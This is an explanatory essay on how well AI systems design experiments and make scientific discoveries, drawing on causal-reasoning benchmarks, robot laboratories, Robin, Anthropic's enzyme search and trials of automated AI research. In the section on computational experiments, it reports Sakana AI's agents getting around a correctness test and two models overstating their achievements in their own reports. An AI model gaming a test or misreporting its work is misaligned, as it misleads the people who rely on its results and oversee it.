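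The "all" rule is harder to establish, because one successful test of two objects together leaves half of the possibilities open. If at least one object is a nexiom, 15 sets of nexioms are possible under each of the two rules, which makes 30 hypotheses. Suppose objects 1 and 2 together switch the machine on. Under the "any" rule, at least one of them must be a nexiom, as in 12 of the 15 sets. Under the "all" rule, no other object can be a nexiom, which leaves three sets: object 1, object 2, or both. So 15 hypotheses remain, and 12 of them involve the wrong rule.

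The player also has to test the objects separately, and failures here are as informative as successes. If object 1 alone doesn't switch the machine on, six hypotheses remain. If object 2 alone doesn't either, the only hypothesis left is that both objects are nexioms and the machine needs both.

Testing one object at a time solves the "any" cases, since each nexiom works alone. Under the "all" rule with two nexioms, all four of those tests fail, which reveals the rule but leaves 11 possible sets of nexioms. The player can then put all the objects on the machine and take them off one at a time. The machine will stop only when a nexiom is missing, so eight tests are always enough.

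A third of the study's 306 adult participants chose their own tests. The table compares their success with that of six models, mostly from 2025. In every case given to the models, two of the four objects were nexioms.

| | "All" cases solved | "Any" cases solved |
|---|---|---|
| People | 34 of 51 | 48 of 51 |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 | 19 of 24 |
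| DeepSeek Reasoner | 8 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

Samiei and colleagues write that even strong models generally do worse than the top human performers in the "all" cases. But they define top performers as people who got everything right, so no model could have beaten them. GPT-5 solved 92% of the "all" cases, compared with 67% for people overall. When they succeeded, GPT-5 used about 10 tests on average and people about 11, so neither was especially efficient.

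Another third of the participants only watched someone else's tests and results. In the "all" cases, 45% of them identified the right objects, compared with 69% of those who chose the tests. Both groups saw the same evidence, all of it from interventions, so better data can't explain the difference. Presumably people learn more from a test that answers a question they already have in mind.

The remaining participants proposed their own tests but saw the results of another person's tests. They did worst, with 12% identifying the right objects. This is weak evidence about the value of planning experiments, because anyone who took those results as answers to their own tests would have been reasoning from false data.

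### When a familiar law is false

Language models have learned a great deal of physics, which could lead them to ignore their experimental results. *SCIGAME* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by altering known laws. A real pendulum's period, the time it takes to swing back and forth, depends on its length but not on its mass. In one altered version, the period grows with the fourth root of the mass, so doubling the mass makes the period 19% longer. The test uses 20 classic laws and 24 relations from papers published between April and September 2026, each in its original form and an altered one.

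Zhao and colleagues tested nine models: GPT-5.5, three versions of GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and four models from other developers. A model had to find the law with no observations, with a few observations the researchers had chosen, or by choosing experiments itself. The table shows how often a model's formula accurately predicted new cases under the altered classic laws.

| Model | No observations | Four preset observations | Its own experiments |
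|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 20% | 95% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 18% | 85% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0% | 15% | 35% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 0% | 10% | 3% |

With no observations, GPT-6 Astra got 57% of the original classic laws right, presumably from memory, but none of the altered ones. When it could experiment, it nearly always followed the evidence rather than its memory. Qwen3.7 Plus did slightly worse with its own experiments than with the preset observations, so being able to experiment doesn't guarantee better results.

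GPT-6 Astra scored high partly because it could collect more data, as the number of experiments had no fixed limit. It averaged about eight experiments per attempt across the whole test, and once ran 485. On altered relations from the recent papers, it made accurate predictions 65% of the time after eight preset observations, but had solved only 31% of the problems by its own eighth experiment. This comparison somewhat understates how well the model did with its own experiments, because it counts an attempt as unsolved if the model was still gathering evidence at that point. The model eventually made accurate predictions for 99% of these relations.

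Under the altered classic laws, GPT-6 Astra's predictions were accurate in 95% of attempts, but it recovered the exact formula in only 1.7%. Zhao and colleagues observe that powerful models tend to fit polynomials to their results instead of looking for a formula with a physical meaning. So GPT-6 Astra could choose informative experiments and still end up with a fitted curve. The standard for an exact match is strict, however. Even when the researchers supplied a formula that contained the right law, GPT-6 Astra achieved an exact match in only 80% of attempts on the original classic laws.

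### Building the method into the system

A designer can also leave the choice of experiment to an ordinary program. In *LLM-AutoSciLab* (Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues, 2026), language models propose rival formulas, and a program picks the experiment for which their predictions differ most. Suppose one formula makes a force equal to 1/r and another makes it 1/r². At r = 1 both predict 1, so measuring there can't distinguish them. Between r = 1 and r = 10, the predictions differ most at r = 2, where they are 0.5 and 0.25. After each experiment, the program fits the formulas to all the data so far. Once one formula holds up when the program refits it to random samples of the data, the system chooses experiments that measure that formula's constants more precisely.

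Kabra and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, with an even smaller model to generate ideas. They tested the system on NewtonBench, a collection of altered physical laws created by Tianshi Zheng and colleagues. The system recovered the correct form of the law in 67.6% of cases, compared with 6.5% when GPT-4o-mini had to choose the experiments without the rest of the system.

A symbolic regression program that couldn't choose its data fitted the numbers accurately in 74.5% of cases but found the correct form of the law in only 24%. In one example, the true law combined a restoring force with a form of damping, but the program added a sine wave that happened to improve the fit.

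Removing the rule for choosing experiments made LLM-AutoSciLab, Kabra and colleagues' system, much less successful. In simulations by Dubova and colleagues, by contrast, random experiments did better than ones chosen this way. But the theories in those simulations could never be exactly right, whereas LLM-AutoSciLab can write down the true law, so eliminating rivals brings it closer to the truth. Its measurements of physical laws also contained no noise, which makes it much safer to reject a formula after one bad prediction.

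Xia, Weyrich and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Perform Controlled Experiments Using Simulation Models*, built a system around GPT-4o that changes one setting of a simulated drug-making process and keeps the rest the same. They asked how to grow crystals with a median size of 50 micrometres. Without the simulator, GPT-4o suggested that to get larger crystals, the mixture should be cooled more slowly, perhaps at 3 °C an hour instead of 5.25. In the simulation, the faster rate produced larger crystals. If the simulator is right about real crystals, the experiment corrected a plausible guess. But changing one setting at a time could miss effects that need two changes at once. For example, fertiliser might help crops in a dry field only if the field is also irrigated.

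A fixed procedure can also help when the rules change partway through. Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026), in *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a machine like the one in the nexiom study. They guided it through four stages: testing single objects, testing combinations, reviewing the evidence and checking the conclusion. A second model checked for signs that a rule had stopped working and, if it found any, prompted the first to investigate. Most of the improvement in accuracy came from the four stages, while the monitoring helped stop the model from settling on an outdated rule. Several researchers on the study work for Amigo AI, the company that developed the design, so independent tests would be useful.

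### Games without instructions

In ARC-AGI-3, a set of video games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a model has to discover what its actions do and what the goal is. As *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) explains, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a list of available actions, such as moving in a direction or clicking on a square. The player isn't told what the objects are or how to complete a level. Later levels combine the same rules in harder ways, so a player who understands the rules can plan ahead.

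The scoring rewards efficient exploration. According to *Schema* (2026), if a person needs h actions to complete a level and the model needs a, the credit for that level is

(h/a)²

up to a maximum of 1.15, and later levels count for more. A model that uses twice as many actions as the person gets a quarter of the credit. One that completes every level but uses ten times as many actions scores 1%. A score near zero therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model learned nothing about the game.

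When the foundation launched the test in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 0.50%, as Buntz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*. Two newer models scored lower that spring, GPT-5.5 with 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 with 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% on the standard setup, and it scored 99.9% with an adapter made for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize's staff noticed that it turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for them. Those rules are a world model, which GPT-6 Astra built from its own interventions.

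In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% with the adapter. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best entry in the year's public competition, from the team Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%. The games are easier to experiment on than most of nature, because an action usually has a visible result straight away and there is little noise. But players have to work out which variables matter, whereas Causal Discovery Bench provides a list of them.

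The two setups differ mainly in what the model retains. In the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra retains only the notes it saves. The adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories, so the model doesn't have to work out again what its earlier actions showed.

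## Have AI systems done experimental science?

Laboratory experiments are slower and messier than the games in ARC-AGI-3, but programs have been choosing and running them for years. A robot scientist in Wales tested hypotheses about yeast almost a decade before Pearl proposed one in 2018.

### Adam and the yeast genes

Ross King and colleagues at Aberystwyth University described this robot, Adam, in *The Automation of Science* (2009). Yeast carries out certain chemical reactions, so it must make the enzymes, the proteins that speed those reactions up. For 13 of these enzymes, Adam's database had no record of which gene holds the instructions. Yeast has about 6,000 genes, so there were about 78,000 possible gene-enzyme pairs.

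People had given Adam a logical model of yeast's chemistry and access to data on the genes of other species. If biologists had found the gene for an enzyme in another organism, Adam looked for a similar gene in yeast and proposed that it coded for the same enzyme. This reduced the 78,000 pairs to 20 hypotheses.

Adam tested them with strains of yeast that each lack one gene. If a gene is needed to make a nutrient, yeast without the gene should grow poorly, and adding the nutrient should increase its growth more than that of normal yeast. For example, normal yeast might grow by 10 units with or without the nutrient, and the altered yeast by 6 units without it and 9 with it. The nutrient then adds 3 units to the altered yeast's growth and nothing to the normal yeast's, an interaction that factorial designs can measure. Normal yeast serves as the control because some nutrients help any yeast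 grow.

Robotic equipment took the strains from a freezer, mixed them with nutrients and measured their growth for days, while a technician supplied materials and removed waste. A program then analysed the growth curves. The results supported 12 hypotheses that had no earlier evidence. King and colleagues checked some of the conclusions by hand, making the proteins and directly measuring what they did. They also found that six of the other hypotheses already had published evidence that was missing from Adam's database. Those six were therefore less novel, but they provided a useful blind test.

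So a machine had gone from hypothesis to result, in a narrow field. People had chosen the form of every hypothesis, which was that a certain gene encodes a certain enzyme. Adam generated its hypotheses from logical rules and database searches, without a neural network fitted to predict the answer.

### New materials that may not have been new

The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, tried to make solid compounds that computer calculations had predicted to be stable. Nathan Szymanski, Gerbrand Ceder and colleagues reported in *Nature* in November 2023 that the lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Programs trained on published recipes proposed ingredients and temperatures. Robots mixed the powders, heated them and took X-ray measurements, which other programs used to identify the products. If less than half of a product was the target compound, another program proposed a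 new recipe.

Leeman, Schoop, Palgrave and colleagues argued in 2024 that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. X-rays passing through a powder produce a pattern of peaks that depends on how the atoms are arranged. Two metals in a crystal can alternate regularly or share the same positions at random, and the two arrangements give very similar patterns, except that the regular one adds some faint peaks. The predictions had covered only regular arrangements. According to the critics, about two thirds of the A-Lab's successes were probably already known materials with random arrangements.

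If the critics are right, the error arose partly because the program didn't consider random arrangements, and such a program may accept a regular one that fits fairly well. Because the A-Lab revised a recipe only when it registered a failure, a false success also ended the search.

Ceder accepted that a person could analyse the patterns better, but still said the project had shown what an autonomous laboratory can do. Uzwyshyn, who writes about AI on a personal site, sees the argument as the project "working as it should", since other chemists checked the claims. Science as a whole did work as it should, but the laboratory's own checks had failed, and people had to find the problem after publication.

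Many automated laboratories have the easier task of finding the settings that give the best score. The review *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories* describes a system that improved an enzyme test after trying only 7% of the possible combinations of settings. *A generalized platform for artificial intelligence-powered autonomous enzyme engineering* presents another, which needs only a protein's sequence and a way to measure how well each variant performs. Such systems run real interventions and produce useful results. But a laboratory can find the best settings without an explanation of why they work, just as the headline program can find the better headline without any model of readers.

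### Robin and a drug for the eye

Language models let people automate a different part of the loop: reading the literature and proposing what to test. In May 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit research organisation in San Francisco, presented a system called Robin. Ali Ghareeb and colleagues published the work in *Nature* a year later.

People chose the disease, dry macular degeneration, which damages the centre of the retina and is a common cause of sight loss in old age. Two of Robin's agents, Crow and Falcon, searched the literature. Robin then proposed that a drug might slow the disease by helping certain retinal cells clear away debris, and suggested drugs to try.

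People did the laboratory work. They gave the drugs to human retinal cells in dishes and measured how much debris the cells took up, compared with untreated cells. A third agent, Finch, analysed the measurements and found that one drug, which blocks an enzyme called ROCK, increased uptake. Robin proposed a follow-up experiment to see which genes the drug made more active. Finch found that one of them was ABCA1, which helps cells pump out fats. Robin used the first results to suggest more drugs, and the best of these was ripasudil, a ROCK blocker that doctors in Japan already prescribed for glaucoma.

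This is a real loop, because a result changed what the system proposed next. But the hypothesis is that the drug makes cells clear more debris and that clearing more debris slows the disease, and the experiments tested only the first part. Testing the second would take a randomized, placebo-controlled trial, and the disease usually progresses over years. The rise in ABCA1 also doesn't prove that this gene explains the effect, since the drug might raise ABCA1 and the uptake of debris separately. Giving the drug again with ABCA1 blocked would help to settle that.

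Google's Co-Scientist, which was described in *Nature* on the same day as Robin, also proposes hypotheses for people to test, including that some existing drugs might work against leukaemia. People still did the bench work for both systems, but in a commentary on them, Olivier Elemento of Weill Cornell Medicine saw a shift towards "a laboratory discovery cycle with AI involved in every step".

Co-Scientist's most publicised success was proposing a hypothesis that researchers had already confirmed but not yet published. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London had worked for years on how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria, and their experiments indicated that the DNA borrows tails from different viruses. When they gave Co-Scientist the question, this was its top hypothesis. *New Scientist* later pointed out that the system had access to a 2023 paper in which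 the team described this DNA as stealing virus tails. Penadés replied that the parts of the answer had been published separately and that the system had put them together. That seems a fair description, and it is a smaller step than finding the answer from nothing.

### Designing proteins for others to test

Some hypotheses are simple enough for a laboratory to test in large numbers. Designs for protein binders are an example. A protein binder is a protein that sticks to a chosen target, such as a molecule on a virus, and many drugs work this way. Each design amounts to a prediction that a certain sequence will bind. In 2025 James Zou and colleagues at Stanford reported that a team of AI agents had designed 92 small antibodies against the virus that causes Covid. In the laboratory, two bound better to recent variants.

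Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports that two of the company's models designed protein binders for 15 targets. At least one design worked for 14 of the targets, and between 22% and 35% of individual designs bound, compared with 10–15% in typical projects. Anthropic published the figures itself, but two outside laboratories did the tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. One of the laboratories, Adaptyv, uses automated equipment. Adaptyv and Anthropic have released the sequences and measurements for other researchers to examine.

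A higher success rate reduces the number of tests needed. If each design independently has a 10% chance of binding, ten designs have a 65% chance of including at least one that works. If each has a 30% chance, that rises to 97%. But a protein that binds isn't yet a drug, and a model can get better at designing binders without adding to our understanding of biology.

### What 950 agents found

In September 2026 Anthropic made a claim closer to a discovery when it announced the first result from its new biology laboratory in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026). Bacteria use CRISPR to defend themselves against viruses, and scientists have turned it into a tool for editing genes. Its DNA contains a row of evenly spaced repeats with other sequences between them. Cells copy this row into short pieces of RNA, a close relative of DNA, and these guide proteins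 to matching DNA.

The company's scientists asked Claude to search a database of 1.9 billion groups of proteins for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the search ran for 21.5 hours without human input, over 949 sessions of agents using Claude Mythos 5. One agent planned and carried out each task, and another reviewed the work. The agents collected about 200,000 groups of enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and filed 19 reports for people to read.

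An agent made the key observation during a side investigation. It was reading the raw DNA next to the gene for an unusual enzyme from a virus that infects bacteria when it wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature. It reported a system with a reverse transcriptase, a partner gene and 3 to 21 copies of a repeat, but without the genes that usually accompany CRISPR.

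Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues argue in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that ordinary search programs would have missed this. Such programs sort DNA by features listed in advance, so they ignore unlisted oddities. Human experts can notice these oddities but can't read billions of sequences. The paper also traces the agent's observation to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. Claude could apply what it had learned by predicting text to a pattern that nobody had told it to look for.

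The laboratory tests were much more limited. Anthropic's scientists, who did all of the bench work, found that cells copy the repeats into a set of distinct short RNAs. Constantin reports that in published data from one infected bacterium, these made up as much as 8% of the virus's RNA after 15 minutes. It would be odd for a virus to make so much of something useless. But the team hadn't shown that the enzyme is active or that it uses these RNAs, so the hypothesis that the RNAs direct the enzyme is still a guess based mainly on resemblance to other systems. Researchers could test it by disabling the enzyme or removing the repeats, then comparing the altered virus with a normal one.

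According to the McGovern Institute, Feng Zhang's laboratory at MIT also searched large databases, used a protein language model to group the results, and noticed regularly spaced repeats in viruses that infect bacteria. But the team then worked out that the repeats encode an RNA guide and determined how the guide interacts with its protein. Zhang reviewed Anthropic's material and called it an exciting example of AI agents contributing to a biological discovery.

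Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, soon disputed the claim that nobody had described the system before, saying that his team had already found it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) reports that the team had studied these enzymes for four years. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that Mestre cites unpublished doctoral work. Mestre's team had also been sharing its research with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Mestre wondered whether Anthropic's system had learned from those conversations. Anthropic denies that it did.

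If Mestre's account of the earlier work is right, Claude was not the first to notice the pattern, but the earlier work is good evidence that the pattern is real, because a second group found it too. Outsiders who don't know what Anthropic trained Claude on can't easily tell whether earlier descriptions of the pattern helped it. The record of Claude's work shows it counting repeats in raw DNA, which is some evidence that it didn't simply recall the pattern, though training on a description could still have made the pattern easier to find.

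### When the laboratory is a computer

Machine learning experiments run on computers. A researcher has an idea for a better way to train a network, trains one network with it and one without it, and compares them. An AI agent can do every step itself, so one might expect AI systems to complete the whole cycle of forming and testing an idea in this field first.

AI systems have done experimental science when a program could reliably score each attempt. In 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to code, a program runs and measures each version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. AlphaEvolve found a faster way to do one of the calculations in training Google's Gemini models, which cut their total training time by about 1%.

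A faulty score can badly mislead such a system. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced that its agents had written code for graphics chips that ran 10 to 100 times faster than standard versions. Outside programmers tried some of the code and found that it was slower, and Sakana AI acknowledged that the system had found a way around the correctness test. The agents had run many real experiments, but those experiments had exploited a flaw in the test.

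Open-ended research is harder. In one trial, reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen, and let them run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. If the human method had raised a score from 50 to 60, for example, the models' methods would have raised it to 51.5 and 50.2. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task, and they already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent.

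GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 overstated their achievements in the reports they wrote about their own work, which may matter more than the low scores. An agent that exaggerates a result will build its next hypothesis on something false, much as the A-Lab stopped looking after a false success. Exaggeration also makes the work harder to use, because a person has to check every claim.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two questions from unpublished research. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who did the original work judged the results and rejected both. Two cases can't give a reliable failure rate, and the judges had their own answers to compare with. But using unpublished questions is a good safeguard against agents recalling the answers, and the outcome agrees with Epoch AI's. In both studies the agents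 could run experiments but lacked good judgment about which to run or what the results meant.

### Tool or discoverer?

People who argue about whether AI systems make discoveries are often thinking of different steps in scientific work. No system has done better than people at every step, and progress on one has sometimes come with setbacks on another.

| Step | Adam | A-Lab | Robin | Anthropic's enzyme search |
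|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | People | People | People | People |
| Proposing a hypothesis | Program | Programs | AI agents | AI agents |
| Doing the physical test | Robot | Robot | People | People |
| Analysing the result | Program | Programs | AI agent | People |
| Revising the hypothesis | Program | Program | AI agents | Not yet reported |

Adam and the A-Lab ran their own experiments but could propose only hypotheses of a fixed kind. Robin and Claude had far more freedom in what they proposed, but people had to test their proposals.

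In his article on the enzyme dispute, *When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?* (MIT Technology Review, 2026), James O'Donnell writes that AI companies present their systems as discoverers rather than as tools like microscopes. Some scientists think this misrepresents how knowledge usually grows, through collaboration and new instruments. O'Donnell accepts that narrowing 200,000 candidates to a few is legitimate scientific work, and that it is notable for a general-purpose chatbot to do it. But he argues that once people ask whether Claude itself made a discovery, they can only call the result a breakthrough or a failure.

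The biologist Lucas Harrington makes the more specific criticism that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. Harrington wants AI companies to keep the standard for a discovery high so that people will appreciate it when an AI finds a fundamentally new biological mechanism.

On the other side, Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, reports that the work is a major advance because the AI did most of it on its own. The philosophers Duede and Friedman, in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, argue more generally that machines can be discoverers. In their account, a discoverer has to cross a gap in knowledge, whatever kind of mind it has, and does not need abilities such as awareness of its own thinking or a broad understanding of the field.

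The history of CRISPR supports part of each position. Yoshizumi Ishino and colleagues first described the repeated DNA sequences in 1987 and wrote that they didn't know what the repeats were for. Experiments didn't confirm until 2007 that the repeats help bacteria resist viruses, and the gene-editing tool followed in 2012. Biologists credit different people with each step, so by their standard, finding unexplained repeats can be a discovery, though a small one until somebody learns what they do. Most odd patterns in DNA presumably never lead to anything like CRISPR.

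The comparison with a microscope fits the A-Lab's X-ray machine better than it fits the agents. The agent that found the repeats had left its assigned path to look at something unusual, which a microscope can't do. Still, the people who started the search chose the enzymes and the database, and later decided which reports to test. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025) predicted that experts would struggle to agree on what counts as a discovery by an AI. Even so, one can assess what such systems can do, step by step, without deciding who gets the credit.

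### The price of a test

Fang, Zitnik and colleagues (2026) argue in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that physical tests now limit progress in biomedicine. Quick, cheap checks have helped AI systems improve results on mathematical problems open for decades, but each biomedical test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer. A system has to learn from rare, late and noisy feedback, and plan over days or months. Several AI systems have proposed hypotheses that laboratories later confirmed, but the evidence that AI systems can complete the whole loop of proposing hypotheses, testing them and learning from the results is still often anecdotal.

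When few hypotheses are right, even modest noise in the tests can make most positive results false. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 hypotheses, of which 10 are right, and a laboratory test gives a positive result for 80% of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones. We would expect 8 correct positives and about 50 false ones, so only about one positive in seven would be right. Repeating the test on the positives would leave about six right hypotheses and two or three wrong ones, but the laboratory would have run more than 1,050 tests in total.

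Proposing ten times as many hypotheses of the same quality would require ten times as many tests, and still only one in seven first-round positives would be right. Proposing better hypotheses helps far more. If 100 of the 1,000 were right, the first round would give 80 correct positives and 45 false ones, so nearly two thirds of the positives would be right. A language model trained on the literature can save a laboratory a great deal of work, provided that the hypotheses it ranks highest are more likely to be true.

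Zitnik and colleagues want AI systems to review hypotheses as results arrive, while scientists choose which experiments to run. The AI would also record the hypothesis behind each result, which would make it harder to present a chance pattern as something the experiment was designed to test.

Engineers can make some tests cheaper. Adam could start more than a thousand experiments a day, and companies such as Adaptyv sell automated tests to anyone with a protein design. *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026), from researchers at Google, proposes using aptamers, short strands of DNA or RNA that stick to chosen molecules, as a practice ground. But robots can't make yeast grow much faster, or show within a month whether a drug preserves people's sight for five years.

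There is also little reliable evidence of how much AI has sped up ordinary laboratories. A widely reported 2024 study by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a student at MIT, claimed that scientists at a large company discovered 44% more materials with AI's help. MIT later said it had no confidence in the study's data, according to an editor's note on Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025).

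Zitnik and colleagues' argument explains why AI has advanced faster in mathematics than in medicine, but slow, expensive tests can't be the only obstacle. Machine learning experiments are quick compared with those in biology, and agents can run them without waiting for people, yet Epoch AI's models still fell far short of the human method. Faster, cheaper tests would have let them try more ideas, but they would also have needed to recognise which results were worth pursuing and report them accurately.
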